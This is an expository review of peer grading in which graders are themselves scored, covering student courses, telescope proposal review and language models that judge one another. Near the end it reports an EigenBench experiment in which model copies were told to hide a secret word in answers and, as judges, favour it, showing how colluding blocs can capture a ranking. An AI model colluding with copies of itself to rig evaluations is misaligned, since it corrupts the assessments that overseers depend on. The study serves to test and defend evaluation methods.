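# Peer grading in which graders are scored on their grading: incentives, accuracy and failures

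## How graders come to be graded

In peer grading, the people who hand in work also grade one another's work. In a typical university course, each student submits an essay or a problem set and then grades four or five pieces by classmates. Software combines the grades each piece receives into its mark. The method saves staff time, and students may learn from judging other people's answers. Massive open online courses (MOOCs) can hardly do without it. Piech, Huang and colleagues (2013), in *Tuned Models of Peer Assessment in MOOCs*, analysed two runs of a course on human-computer interaction in which about 7,200 students gave one another 63,199 grades.

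Research funders and observatories use a form of peer grading called distributed peer review, in which applicants for grants or telescope time must review other applicants' proposals. The Volkswagen Foundation uses it and names the Dutch Research Council, the European Southern Observatory and UK Research and Innovation as other users. ALMA, an array of radio telescopes in Chile, has judged nearly all its proposals this way since 2022, roughly 1,600 to 1,700 a year with ten reviews each, according to *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026). Engineers now also have language models grade each other's work. In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) train pairs of models that each solve a task and then accept or reject the other's answer.

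In some of these schemes an agent's result also depends on how well it grades. (An agent here is anyone or anything that does the work and the grading: a student, an applicant, a crowd worker, a language model.) The agent then gets two scores. Its work score is for its own work, and comes from the grades its peers gave. Its grader score is for how well it graded the others. A simple way to combine them is a weighted average,

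$$F_u = (1-w)\,W_u + w\,G_u,$$

where $W_u$ and $G_u$ are the work score and grader score of agent $u$, and $w$ is the share that grading carries. de Alfaro, Shavlovsky and Polychronopoulos (2015), in *Incentives for Truthful Peer Grading*, work through a typical class with $w = 0.25$. A student there with 8 out of 10 for her homework and 6 for her grading ends up with 7.5.

In *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, Burrell and Schoenebeck (2021) call the scoring of graders "meta-grading" and distinguish it from computing scores for the work. Combining several noisy grades into one score for the work is mostly a statistical problem. Scoring graders raises a problem of incentives, because a grader's score depends directly on what she chooses to report.

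### Why anyone would score the graders

The obvious reason to grade graders is that grading takes effort and earns them little. To estimate this roughly, de Alfaro and colleagues suppose that a student who already has a presentable homework solution gains one more point for each extra hour spent on it. If homework counts for 75% of the result, that hour adds 0.75 points to her result. Five reviews at five minutes each take 25 minutes, so she gives up about 0.3 points to do them. If her grading doesn't count, she gains nothing in return, because she never grades her own submission and her grades for other people cannot raise her work score. A student who cares only about her result would enter five arbitrary grades and go back to her homework.

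Senior reviewers face a similar trade-off. *Telescope time without tears* (Merrifield and Saari, 2009) begins with the 113 telescope applications on Merrifield's desk, which would have filled a working week at twenty minutes each. Merrifield and Saari noted that panel members who review well are also asked to review more. They proposed moving an applicant's own proposal a modest number of places up the ranking if she had reviewed well. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) tried this in 2013. Under its *Information to Principal Investigators (PIs) Planning to Submit Proposals*, an applicant's proposal could rise at most two places if she ranked the other proposals as the group did.

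ALMA makes reviewing compulsory. A team that fails to deliver its ten reviews loses its own proposal, regardless of merit. This rule secures about 16,000 reviews a year but doesn't ensure that they are good. In 2025 ALMA asked reviewers to rate other people's written comments without seeing who wrote them or what rank went with them. The 228 who took part rated 54% of the reviews as high quality, 36% as adequate and 10% as low. Since every proposal gets ten reviews, Carpenter and Corvillón calculate that about 65% of applicants receive at least one low-quality review. They suspect that compulsion adds to the problem, since people who would otherwise have declined now have to write something. The 10% is still lower than in the surveys they cite of computer science conferences, where 15 to 30% of reviews counted as unhelpful. Scoring graders is meant to reduce this ordinary carelessness, but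 the ALMA figures don't show how much of it a score would remove.

Another reason to grade graders is that judging well may itself show mastery. Someone who can spot the gap in a classmate's proof probably understands the proof. *The PeerRank Method for Peer Assessment* (Walsh, 2014) assumes this and weights each grader's opinion by the grader's own grade. Piech and colleagues found a real but loose relation in their data, with high-scoring students "somewhat more reliable" as graders.

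A grader's score belongs in a course mark if it is evidence of mastery. If it is instead a reward for the work of grading, it distorts the result a little, so the designer has to keep it small. Merrifield and Saari openly describe their bonus as a reward. They compare it to the guaranteed observing time that observatories give to astronomers who build instruments, and they suggest keeping it within the range over which reviewers already disagree.

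### What to compare a grader with

To score a grader, a designer needs a reference grade, meaning something to hold the grader's report against. Known schemes use one of four things, or a mixture:

- An expert's grade. A teacher grades a sample of the same papers (a spot check), and students score well if they land near the teacher.
- The consensus grade, which is the single grade computed from all the peer grades of a paper by averaging or weighting. No teacher has to read anything.
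- Another peer's report. In the simplest version, output agreement, a grader earns 1 if her grade equals that of a classmate who read the same paper and 0 if it differs.
- The evidence that the verdict rests on. Luo and colleagues penalise a model for accepting its partner's answer before the partner's full work log has arrived, even if the answer was right. Paul, Mantravadi and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Success*, a review of 122 studies, mention a classroom relative: graders lost marks for giving low grades without a justification.

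For the first two, $q_i$ is the grade that paper $i$ deserves, $g_{iu}$ is the grade that grader $u$ gives it, and $r_i$ is the reference grade. A common grader score starts from the squared error $(g_{iu} - r_i)^2$, averaged over the papers that $u$ graded, and a smaller average is better.

### Good graders, bad graders and lazy ones

Graders go wrong in two ways. Bias is a systematic tendency to grade too high or too low. Reliability is how little a grader's grades scatter once the bias is out of the way. Piech and colleagues write both into one line:

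$$g_{iu} = q_i + b_u + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{variance of the noise} = 1/\tau_u,$$

with $b_u$ for the bias and $\tau_u$ for the reliability.

Suppose Ann gives every paper exactly one point too many, so her bias is +1 and her error variance is 0. Ben gives half the papers two points too many and the other half two too few, so his bias is 0, his error variance is 4 and his reliability is 1/4. A grader's average squared error against the deserved grade is the variance plus the square of the bias, which is 1 for Ann and 4 for Ben. Once Ann's bias is known, the software can also correct for it by subtracting a point from every grade she gives, but no such correction exists for Ben.

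A grader follows an uninformative strategy when her grades do not depend on the work she is grading. For example, she might give everyone a 10, or give everyone a 7 because that is the usual class average.

A grader's best strategy depends on what the other graders do. In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no one can gain by changing only their own. Suppose a class scores graders by their squared distance from the average grade, and everyone gives every paper a 10. Nadia reads one paper properly and gives it the 6 it deserves. The paper's other three graders gave it 10, so the average is 9, and Nadia's squared error is 9 while theirs is 1 each. If she had written 10 without reading, her error would have been 0. Nobody gains by being the first to read, so giving every paper a 10 is an equilibrium. de Alfaro and colleagues, who built the homework tool CrowdGrader,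 have seen real classes gradually reach this equilibrium.

A rule is incentive-compatible if honest reporting is an equilibrium under it. That promises less than the name suggests. Put Nadia in a class where everyone else reads carefully, sees that the paper deserves a 6 and writes 6. Now 6 is her best answer too. So under the very same rule honesty is an equilibrium, and so is the all-10 habit, which takes less work. (Once graders make mistakes, even the honest equilibrium is only approximate. A student who reads a paper as a perfect 10 can expect her classmates to land a bit lower, and it pays her to shade her grade towards theirs.)

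### One paper, three graders

Suppose a paper deserves a 6 and three students grade it. Two write 6 and the third writes 9. The mean is 7, so the squared error from the mean is 1 for each honest grader and 4 for the third, which seems fair.

If one of the honest graders is replaced so that the grades are 6, 9 and 9, the mean is 8. The remaining honest grader then has a squared error of 4, while the two who were three points off have 1 each. Her penalty has quadrupled, even though she gave the same paper the same grade, because one of the other graders changed.

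It is tempting to blame the plain average, but other kinds of consensus do no better here:

| Reference grade | Grades 6, 6, 9: error of each 6 | Grades 6, 6, 9: error of the 9 | Grades 6, 9, 9: error of the 6 | Grades 6, 9, 9: error of each 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all three | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Mean of the other two | 2.25 | 9 | 9 | 2.25 |
| Median | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Expert's grade (6) | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

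Merrifield and Saari suggest leaving a grader's own report out of the consensus so that she cannot pull it towards her own grade. This works, but it also raises her error from 4 to 9 when she is outnumbered. Matching her against a single classmate has the same weakness. An honest grader who gives a 6 agrees with one of her two peers if they give 6 and 9, but with neither if both give 9. Only comparison with the expert's grade gives her the same score in both cases, and this takes an expert's time.

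The calculation also can't show why a grader gave a 9. The grader may have skimmed the paper, helped a friend, or seen something the others missed. Astronomers faced this problem when the Gemini Observatory planned to have applicants review each other's proposals. Mason, Côté and colleagues (2014) report in *The Gemini Observatory Fast Turnaround Program* that some wanted to mark down the proposals of reviewers whose grades differed most from the rest, because those reviewers might be sabotaging competitors. Others warned that this would punish honest differences of opinion. Both concerns were reasonable, but the grades alone can't show which one applies to a given reviewer.

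### Three questions to keep apart

Whether such a scheme "works" can mean several things, and a scheme may do well on one and badly on another.

Most of the theory is about whether the rule rewards honest effort, that is, whether a student who cares only about her result would read the papers and report what she found.

The scores given to the work can also be inaccurate. In the three-grader example, a student whose paper deserved a 6 received a 7 or an 8, however the graders themselves were scored. Piech and colleagues cite an estimate that in the first run of their course, 43% of submissions got a grade more than ten percentage points away from the staff's. By estimating each grader's bias and reliability, they cut the typical error on that run by over 30% compared with taking the median. They measured error against the average grade from the large crowd of students who had graded the same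 test submissions, not against the staff's grades. They made these corrections after the grading was done, without having to reward graders for accuracy.

Burrell and Schoenebeck use the term "measurement integrity" for how closely graders' rewards match the quality of their grading. A rule can reward honest effort on average and still have low measurement integrity. In their illustration, an 80% chance of an A and a 20% chance of an F is not equivalent to a B, since a student who graded carefully could still get the F. Luck can affect scores a lot because students usually grade only three to six submissions per assignment. In their simulations, the rules that measured skill best were also very easy to game, so the designer may have to choose between measuring skill accurately and preventing gaming.

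Grading skill may also vary from one assignment to the next. Piech and colleagues found a correlation of 0.33 between a student's bias on one assignment and on the next, while reliability carried over much less. Reliability was estimated from four or five grades per student, so this may reflect noise in the estimates more than changes in how students grade.

What counts as skill in grading depends on what the designer asks graders to do. Merrifield and Saari tell applicants to rank proposals in the order they think the community would choose, not the order they prefer themselves, because they believe no objectively right order exists. Under that instruction, a high grader score means that an astronomer knows her colleagues' taste. In an algorithms course, a proof is either correct or incorrect, but a student could earn the same score just by learning to predict her classmates' grades.

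## Weighting each grader by its own grade

Most peer-assessment software counts every grader equally and takes the mean or median of their grades, according to *Interactive and Iterative Peer Assessment* (2022). Walsh's PeerRank instead gives more weight to graders whose own work is graded higher. It uses the grades it calculates as the weights in that same calculation, so it needs no teacher or separate test of grading skill.

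### The rule

Every agent grades every agent's work, including its own, on a scale from 0 to 1. $A_{ij}$ is the grade that agent $j$ gives to agent $i$. With $m$ agents, the grades form an $m \times m$ grade matrix. Row $i$ contains the grades that agent $i$ received, and column $j$ contains the grades that agent $j$ gave.

The calculation starts from each agent's plain average and then repeats one step:

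$$X_i^{n+1} = (1-\alpha)\,X_i^n + \alpha\,\frac{\sum_j X_j^n A_{ij}}{\sum_j X_j^n}.$$

Here $X_i^n$ is agent $i$'s grade after $n$ rounds. The fraction is the average of the grades that $i$ received, weighted by each grader's own current grade. Suppose Dora's essay got 0.9 from a student whose own grade is 0.8, and 0.5 from a student whose own grade is 0.4. The weighted average is 0.77, compared with a plain average of 0.70. The parameter $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far each round moves from the old grade towards the new one, and mostly affects the speed of the process.

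Once Dora's grade changes, her weight as a grader changes too, and everyone she graded needs a new grade. The rounds continue until nothing moves. At that fixed point $\alpha$ cancels out, which leaves

$$\sum_j A_{ij} X_j = \lambda X_i, \qquad \lambda = \sum_j X_j.$$

The final grades are an eigenvector of the grade matrix, which means that multiplying them by the matrix scales every grade by the same factor, $\lambda$.

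PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, is circular in the same way, because a link counts for more if it comes from a page that itself ranks highly. An important difference is that PageRank divides a fixed amount of rank among each page's links, so each extra link makes the others count for less. PeerRank has no such limit, so a grader can give everyone a 1.

### Which axioms hold

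Walsh checked the rule against several axioms from the theory of voting and prize-giving. Final grades always stay between 0 and 1. If everyone gives an agent the same grade, the agent ends up with that grade (unanimity). Any list of final grades can occur, and swapping two agents in the matrix swaps their results. Every agent can also change the outcome (no dummies). To prove this, Walsh starts with a group in which everyone gives everyone a 1, then has one agent switch to giving 0 to all. The formula then gives everyone $(m-1)/m$, or 0.9 in a group of ten, not the 0 that Walsh states for the agent who switched. The axiom still holds despite this error, but an agent who gives everyone a 0 loses no more than the others do.

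Under PeerRank, the grades an agent gives can affect its own grade, so the rule is not impartial. If Dora suspects that Kim liked her essay, she can give Kim a higher grade. Kim's opinion then counts for more, and Dora's own grade rises. Impartial rules are designed to make this impossible. Walsh deliberately let the grades an agent gives affect its own grade because he wanted good grading to improve the grader's result.

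The rule isn't monotonic either. A higher grade for Kim gives more weight to all of Kim's reports, which hurts anyone she marked harshly. (Kim herself can't lose by it under the basic rule, as long as all the grades in the matrix are above zero.)

### Careful graders in the minority

Walsh illustrates the rule with good agents and bad agents. The good agents grade correctly, giving each other a 1 and the bad agents a 0. The bad agents give everyone a 1. Walsh writes that the good agents keep their grade of 1 while the bad agents' grade falls to 0.

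This holds only if the bad agents are not in the majority. Let there be $g$ good agents and $b$ bad ones, and let $X$ be the bad agents' grade. A bad agent receives 0 from $g$ graders of weight 1, and 1 from $b$ graders of weight $X$, so at the fixed point

$$X = \frac{bX}{g + bX}.$$

The solutions are $X = 0$ and $X = 1 - g/b$. When $b$ exceeds $g$, the second is positive and the rounds converge to it. With 4 good agents and 6 bad ones, the bad agents start from an average of 0.60. If $\alpha$ is close to 1, they drop to about 0.47, then 0.42, then 0.38, and settle at 1/3. With a single good agent among ten, they settle at 0.89, compared with 0.90 under plain averaging. The weighting lowers careless graders' grades, but it has almost no effect when nearly everyone is careless.

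These bad agents are only lazy, and they still give the good agents full marks. Suppose they instead give 1 to one another and 0 to the good agents. The matrix then contains two blocs, each of which passes its own members and fails the other's, and nothing in it shows which bloc is honest. With $\alpha$ close to 1, each round multiplies the ratio between the two blocs' grades by the ratio of their sizes, so the larger bloc ends at 1 and the smaller at 0.

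A split of 51 to 49 ends the same way, but more slowly. Averaging would have left the two blocs at 0.51 and 0.49. A class that divides over whether an essay should argue a thesis or survey the literature could produce something close to this without any collusion. Walsh recommends the method for subjects with objective answers because it favours consensus.

### Adding a reward for accuracy

The rule so far gives nobody a reason to grade accurately, as Walsh points out. His generalised version therefore adds a term:

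$$X_i^{n+1} = (1-\alpha-\beta)\,X_i^n + \alpha\,\frac{\sum_j X_j^n A_{ij}}{\sum_j X_j^n} + \frac{\beta}{m}\sum_j \bigl(1 - |A_{ji} - X_j^n|\bigr).$$

The last sum compares each grade that $i$ gave with the current grade of the agent who received it. A grader whose grades all match earns the full $\beta$, and one whose grades are all off by the whole scale earns nothing.

At the fixed point, an agent's grade is $(\alpha W_i + \beta G_i)/(\alpha+\beta)$, where $W_i$ is the weighted average of the grades it received and $G_i$ is its average accuracy as a grader. This is the usual combination of work score and grader score, in which grading has a share of $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. Walsh sets $\alpha = \beta = 0.1$ in all his experiments, so grading makes up half of an agent's grade. This combined grade, rather than the work score alone, is both the agent's weight as a grader and the reference grade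 for everyone who graded it.

That choice raises the whole scale. Suppose $\alpha = \beta$ and every report in the matrix equals $k$. Solving for the fixed point gives

$$X = \frac{1+2k}{3}.$$

If everyone agrees that all the work deserves 0.6, everyone ends up with 0.73, because the agents also earn credit for agreeing with one another. Unanimity therefore no longer holds. Some lists of grades also become impossible. With $\alpha = \beta$, if all members of a group get the same grade, that grade is at least 1/3, however bad the work.

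The shift also undermines the incentive to grade honestly. In a group of ten where everyone gives 0.6, one student can give the nine others 0.73 instead. Her reports then match the final grades, and her own result rises from 0.73 to about 0.79. If the others copy her, the final grades rise again, and a student can gain by reporting even higher ones. This stops only when everyone gives and receives 1, the highest possible grade. In this example, giving everyone 1 is an equilibrium even though it is uninformative, and honest reporting is not.

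The new term produces odd outcomes for Walsh's good and bad agents. The table shows them for 4 good agents and 6 bad ones. These figures follow from his formulas but are not in his paper.

| What the six bad agents do | Who | Plain average | PeerRank | Generalised, $\alpha=\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give everyone 1 | Good | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Give everyone 1 | Bad | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
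| Give 1 to each other, 0 to the good | Good | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Give 1 to each other, 0 to the good | Bad | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |

In the lazy case, the term that should reward accuracy helps the bad agents, who grade carelessly, and hurts the good agents, who grade carefully. The bad agents' final grade is 0.61, which is closer to the 1 they gave each other than to the 0 they got from the good agents. Their accuracy score is 0.67, compared with 0.54 for the good agents.

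### Where the gain in the simulations comes from

Walsh tested the generalised rule on synthetic data and found it much more accurate than averaging. In his standard set-up, ten agents with true marks out of 100 give each other whole-number grades out of 10. When the mean true mark was above 65, the rule's typical error was 4 marks or less, while averaging was mostly off by more than 10. With ten to twenty agents, the rule's error was less than a third of the error from averaging.

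The simulated grades come from a model in which each agent in effect sits a ten-question exam. An agent with a true mark of 70 answers each question correctly with probability 0.7, and marks each of the others' answers correctly with the same probability. The model therefore assumes that good performers grade well, and the weighting depends on this assumption. Piech and colleagues found only a loose relation between how well their students performed and how well they graded.

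The model also pulls peer grades towards the middle. When an agent with a true mark of 0.70 grades another agent with the same mark, she credits 70% of the right answers and mistakenly credits 30% of the wrong ones, so the expected grade is $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$. As more of these grades are averaged, the average gets closer to 0.58, not 0.70. By the formula for identical reports, the $\beta$ term then raises 0.58 to about 0.72, which happens to be close to the true mark.

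The same two steps for other marks, a check that Walsh did not publish, give the following:

| True mark | Average peer grade | After the $\beta$ term | Error of averaging | Error after the $\beta$ term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 67 | 0 | 17 |
| 60 | 52 | 68 | 8 | 8 |
| 65 | 54.5 | 69.7 | 10.5 | 4.7 |
| 70 | 58 | 72 | 12 | 2 |
| 80 | 68 | 78.7 | 12 | 1.3 |
| 90 | 82 | 88 | 8 | 2 |

This crude calculation ignores the weighting, yet it reproduces the main features of Walsh's result. The generalised rule becomes more accurate than averaging at a mean mark of 60, as it did in his simulation, and its error falls to about 4 or 5 marks at a mean of 65. When the mean mark is 70, the true marks in this test have a standard deviation of under 5, so all the graders get about the same weight, and weighting changes the expected grade by only about a tenth of a mark. Nearly all of the gain here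 seems to come from a shift in the overall level of the grades. A teacher who knew the marking model could have made the same correction to a plain average.

Two of Walsh's own observations fit this reading. Averaging did best when he inflated the peers' marks by about half, which he attributed to averaging's tendency to underestimate marks in his model. When he drew marks from a normal distribution, the generalised rule beat averaging except when the marks were very spread out, even though graders then differ most in ability and weighting by ability should help most.

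The gain disappeared on real essays. *Improving essay peer grading accuracy in MOOCs using personalized weights* (García-Martínez, Cerezo and colleagues, 2024) used 91 essays from an online philosophy course. Three students and the instructor graded each essay with the same rubric. The correlation with the instructor's grades was 0.517 for the plain mean, 0.513 for PeerRank and 0.381 for the generalised rule. PeerRank could hardly have differed from the mean, because the averaged grades clustered around 7.6 out of 10, which made the weights nearly equal. García-Martínez and colleagues suggest that the generalised rule probably did worse because it mixes in each student's accuracy as a grader, which is not part of the instructor's grade for the essay.

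Weighting graders by their marks in the course's multiple-choice tests did help, raising the correlation to 0.74 for the mean and 0.77 for the median. That jump is surprisingly large for three grades per essay and comes from a single small course, so the result needs repeating. But test marks have a clear advantage over PeerRank's weights because no classmate can change them.

### Weighting by measured accuracy

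A grader's own grade is an indirect measure of how well she grades. The Vancouver algorithm, which de Alfaro and Shavlovsky (2013), in *CrowdGrader*, built into their homework tool, estimates her accuracy from her grading instead. It rests on a standard fact of statistics. If several independent, unbiased graders judge paper $i$, and grader $u$ has error variance $v_u$, the most precise combination is

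$$\hat q_i = \frac{\sum_u g_{iu}/v_u}{\sum_u 1/v_u}.$$

Each grade counts in proportion to the grader's reliability. If one grader has a variance of 1 and another has a variance of 4, the plain mean of their grades has a variance of 1.25, which is worse than the better grader alone. Giving the better grader four times the weight of the other reduces the variance to 0.8.

Nobody knows the variances in advance, so the algorithm estimates them iteratively. It first treats all graders alike and computes a consensus grade for each paper. It then estimates each grader's variance from her squared distances to the consensus, recomputes the consensus with the new weights, and repeats. Two precautions keep a grader's own grade from counting as evidence of her accuracy. The algorithm compares her grade for a paper with a consensus that leaves that grade out, and it bases her weight on a paper only on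 the other papers she graded, not on her own homework.

In simulations with 50 students and six reviews each, de Alfaro and Shavlovsky's Vancouver algorithm cut the typical error from 0.69 to 0.15 in one setting and from 1.21 to 0.38 in another. Results were mixed on four assignments from real classes, where they compared consensus grades with an expert's. Vancouver's grades correlated better with the expert's than the plain average did on an Android assignment (0.49 against 0.39) and slightly better on a Java one (0.87 against 0.85), but worse on two C++ assignments (0.69 against 0.75, and 0.80 against 0.84).

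Many of the bad grades in the C++ class came from students whose computers could not compile a classmate's program. Such a failure is a poor predictor of how well the student will grade the next paper, so weighting graders by their past errors doesn't help. A separate check used identical work that some C++ students had handed in because they had worked in groups. Vancouver gave the identical submissions more similar grades than averaging did on three of four assignments, though one of those three had only six pairs.

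CrowdGrader computes the consensus grade for a student's work before adding her credit for reviewing, so that credit can't raise the grade against which the software judges her reviewers. Walsh conjectured that including the reward in the fixed-point calculation was more robust, but doing so causes the inflation from 0.6 to 0.73.

Vancouver still measures accuracy against the other graders. If most of the class gives every paper a 10, those students have small estimated variances and get most of the weight. Vancouver protects against a few bad graders among many decent ones. Similar weighting works in the same situation for language models that judge other models. In *CoEval* (2026), weighting each judge by its agreement with the panel raised the rank correlation with the models' true accuracy from 0.88 to 0.92. When a judge that answered at random joined the panel, the full method, which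 also weights the test questions, gave it no weight. Weighting sometimes changes little. In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026), it moved none of the top seven models by more than one place.

### Language models that judge one another

Li, Patel and Du (2023), in *PRD*, applied Walsh's idea to language models. The models answer the same questions and then judge each other's answers in pairs. Each model's weight as a judge depends on its win rate, and the calculation repeats until the scores settle. Before every round, the method rescales the weights so that the weakest model gets 0. Three models with win rates of 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45 would get weights of 0.67, 0.33 and 0, although they are almost equally good.

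*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) is a more elaborate version, designed to measure traits such as kindness, for which no answer key exists. It takes a group of models, a set of everyday questions and a "constitution", a short list of criteria for the trait. Two models answer a question without seeing the criteria. A third is given the constitution and both answers, but not the names of the models that wrote them. It comments on each answer, then picks the better one or declares a tie. It judges the pair in both orders, and if it picks a different answer when the order is swapped, the result counts as a tie.

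From these comparisons a statistical model estimates how strongly each judge favours each candidate. The estimates go into a trust matrix, in which $T_{ij}$ is the probability that judge $i$ would pick model $j$'s answer as the best in the whole group. The scores $t$ then solve

$$t_j = \sum_i t_i\,T_{ij}.$$

Chang and colleagues imagine the models taking turns as judge, with each judge appointing as its successor the model it thinks answered best. Then $t_j$ is the share of time that model $j$ spends as judge. They find $t$ with EigenTrust, which other researchers had designed to limit the influence of malicious members in peer-to-peer networks. *Zoo of Centralities* (2025), an encyclopedia of network measures, notes that for simple links EigenTrust is equivalent to PageRank without the random jumps.

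Like Walsh's weighting, this one depends on a premise about judges, here that a model that fits the constitution better also judges better. Chang and colleagues think this is plausible for kindness but doubt that plain-spoken models are better at recognising plain speech.

They ranked eight models on kindness from about 30,000 comparisons and converted the scores to a chess-style scale where an average model scores 1500. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 1551 and Llama 4 Maverick last with 1435. The models' self-ratings were a poor guide to this ranking. Grok 4 rated its own kindness as perfect but came sixth, and Claude 4 Sonnet came third despite giving itself the lowest rating of the eight.

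To check the scores against people, Chang and colleagues asked seven humans, some of whom co-wrote the paper, to judge about 50 scenarios each. The average distance between trust scores was 0.3130 for a human and a model and 0.366 for two different humans, so the models were on average closer to the humans than the humans were to one another. Chang and colleagues report 0.3133 for the human figure because their formula also counts each person's distance to herself, which is zero. They conclude that models approximate human judgments about as well as humans approximate each other. The models' closer match under the corrected figure may only mean that 50 scenarios per person produce noisy scores.

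A more reliable check used GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Fifteen models judged each other's answers without seeing the answer key. The resulting ranking was 12 swaps of adjacent models away from the ranking by actual accuracy (a Kendall correlation of about 0.77), and the bottom four models were in the right order. The largest error was for Kimi K2, which ranked third by accuracy but eighth by its peers' judgment.

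This shows that a group of models can jointly sort its members by knowledge. It is weaker evidence for weighting by the eigenvector, because the weights were fairly equal, with the most trusted model having only 1.6 times the weight of the least trusted. Chang and colleagues compare their ranking with a random one, but comparing it with an equal-weight average of the same judgments would be a harder test.

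Equal weights did well in another study, *Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026), which had twelve models score each other's answers and took the plain mean, leaving out self-ratings. The means correlated at 0.90 with accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and at 0.87 with accuracy on school mathematics problems. On separate questions that the models wrote themselves, correcting for harsh and lenient judges changed no model's rank by more than two places.

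### Blocs under a fixed budget of trust

Every row of EigenBench's trust matrix adds up to 1, so a judge can only favour one model at the expense of others. Under such a rule, Walsh's lazy agents would lose all their trust, even as a majority of six out of ten, because in every round they would pass some of it to the good agents and get none back.

Two hostile blocs also end up with closer scores than they would under PeerRank. Suppose one bloc has six models and the other has four, and every judge is ten times as likely to pick a given member of its own bloc as a given outsider. Solving for $t$, each member of the larger bloc gets 1.39 times the score of a member of the smaller one. With equal weights for all judges the ratio would be only 1.06, so the eigenvector weights still amplify the majority's advantage. But the ratio can't exceed 6/4 however partisan the judges become, whereas PeerRank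 would drive the smaller bloc's scores to zero. On EigenBench's scale, a ratio of 1.39 is 57 points, about half the distance between first and last place in the kindness ranking.

Chang and colleagues tried an attack of this kind by telling copies of a model to put a secret word into their answers and, as judges, to prefer any answer that contained it. They added up to five of these copies to a group of three ordinary models. The colluding copies' scores rose quickly as their number grew, even though they did not always follow the instruction to favour one another. Chang and colleagues expect that, with a more forceful prompt, the copies would take over the ranking once they were a majority. The scores of the three ordinary models hardly changed, which is only limited reassurance because the scale was pinned to those models' average, so only the gaps between them could have moved.

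One defence is to give outside judges part of the weight. In a variant of EigenBench, humans who judge the models but aren't candidates hold a fixed share of the weight. A bloc of models can't take over that share, however large the bloc grows. The test marks in the philosophy course worked in a similar way.

Nordfors (2026), in *The Metanym Game*, objects to using one number both to rank a model and to weight its judgments. In his benchmark, twelve models write analogies and rate each other's for factual accuracy. He subtracts each judge's average leniency from its ratings, then factorises the table of ratings to get separate scores for judging and writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, was the best judge but only a middling writer. However, the judging score still measures agreement with the other judges. When Nordfors built an artificial judge that copied the consensus and then reversed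 a fifth of its verdicts, it lost most of its score. A judge that disagreed with the others because they were wrong would be penalised in the same way.

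## Scoring graders by agreement with the consensus

The usual consensus rule scores a grader by her average squared error, or loss, with the mean grade of each paper as the reference grade:

$$L_u = \frac{1}{n_u}\sum_{i}\left(g_{iu}-\bar g_i\right)^2.$$

Here $n_u$ is the number of papers that grader $u$ graded, and $\bar g_i$ is the mean of the grades given to paper $i$, including hers. In the examples below, grades run from 0 to 10 and each paper has five graders. The grader score is 10 minus the loss and makes up 25% of the result.

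Suppose a grader gives a paper the grade $g$ and the other four graders average $m$. The mean of all five grades is four fifths of the way from $g$ to $m$, so her loss, the squared difference between her grade and that mean, is $0.64\,(g-m)^2$. Her best report is therefore the average she expects from the others, and reading the paper improves her score only if it helps her predict that average.

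### Why the shared grade is a 10

Giving every paper a 10 is only one of the lazy equilibria under this rule. For any grade $c$, if all students give every paper $c$, every loss is 0.

Students prefer higher constants, because $c$ is also everyone's work score. In a class that gives only 4s, each student gets $0.75 \times 4 + 0.25 \times 10 = 5.5$. With 7s everyone gets 7.75, and with 10s everyone gets 10, the highest possible score. An honest class whose papers deserve a 7 on average, and whose graders have an average loss of 1, averages 7.5 after each student spends 25 minutes reviewing.

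Students could also agree perfectly by using a formula that turns each submission's text into an arbitrary grade. de Alfaro and colleagues dismiss this possibility because students who got a 0 from the formula would object. The researchers have never seen such a scheme in CrowdGrader. When everyone gives 10s, no one's mark goes down, though strong students no longer stand out, and the students don't have to meet to arrange it.

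### How a class slid into it

In 2013, after the first few courses, de Alfaro and Shavlovsky reported that counting grading as 25% of the result motivated students well enough. By 2015 they had seen this incentive fail. In one class, 83 students did 27 homework assignments and each graded five submissions per assignment. The first assignments were fairly easy, and many submissions deserved full marks. As the course went on, more and more students gave the maximum to everything they graded, and by the 13th assignment 60% of them did. Submissions with obvious flaws got high grades. Students who still graded carefully got low grader scores because they disagreed with the consensus.

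The instructor then announced a new procedure that would penalise this behaviour, and the share of students giving only top grades fell sharply on the 14th assignment. But the hastily designed procedure did not work, and the students went back to inflating grades. The drop suggests that many of the earlier 10s were not honest, since the homework is unlikely to have got much worse in the week of the announcement.

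Across 93 assignments with 8,190 submissions, in classes of at least 50 students, 24.3% of graders gave only top grades. Some of them had drawn five good submissions, so fewer than 24.3% gave everyone 10s without reading. But the figure also excludes anyone who gave every paper a 9 without opening it.

According to de Alfaro and colleagues, the honest students saw what a first group was doing and joined in, both to save time and to stop losing marks. The arithmetic supports this account. Suppose a paper deserves a 7, and each of a student's four co-graders either reads it and writes 7 or writes 10 without looking:

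| Co-graders who write 10 | Her loss if she writes 7 | Her loss if she writes 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.76 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 3.24 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 3.24 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 5.76 | 0 |

Once half the class gives only 10s, a student no longer gains on average by grading honestly. If the 25 minutes of reviewing are also counted as a loss of about 0.3 points, as in de Alfaro and colleagues' estimate, she does better by switching to all 10s once about 39% of the class has done so. Each student who switches slightly weakens the incentive for the rest to stay honest.

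Easy homework makes this worse. If the papers deserve a 9, writing 9 instead of 10 adds at most 0.16 points to her result, even when all her classmates are careful, so reading is never worth the time. De Alfaro and colleagues note more generally that students have little reason to read when most submissions are similar in quality and that quality is easy to guess, and say they observed this in practice. Students in a course that opens with easy assignments may therefore learn early that 10 is the normal grade.

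### Ranking instead of grading

A student who has to rank five submissions cannot put them all first, and any order that students agreed on in advance would place some of their submissions low. Ranking therefore rules out the habit of giving every submission a 10, although students still need some reason not to rank at random.

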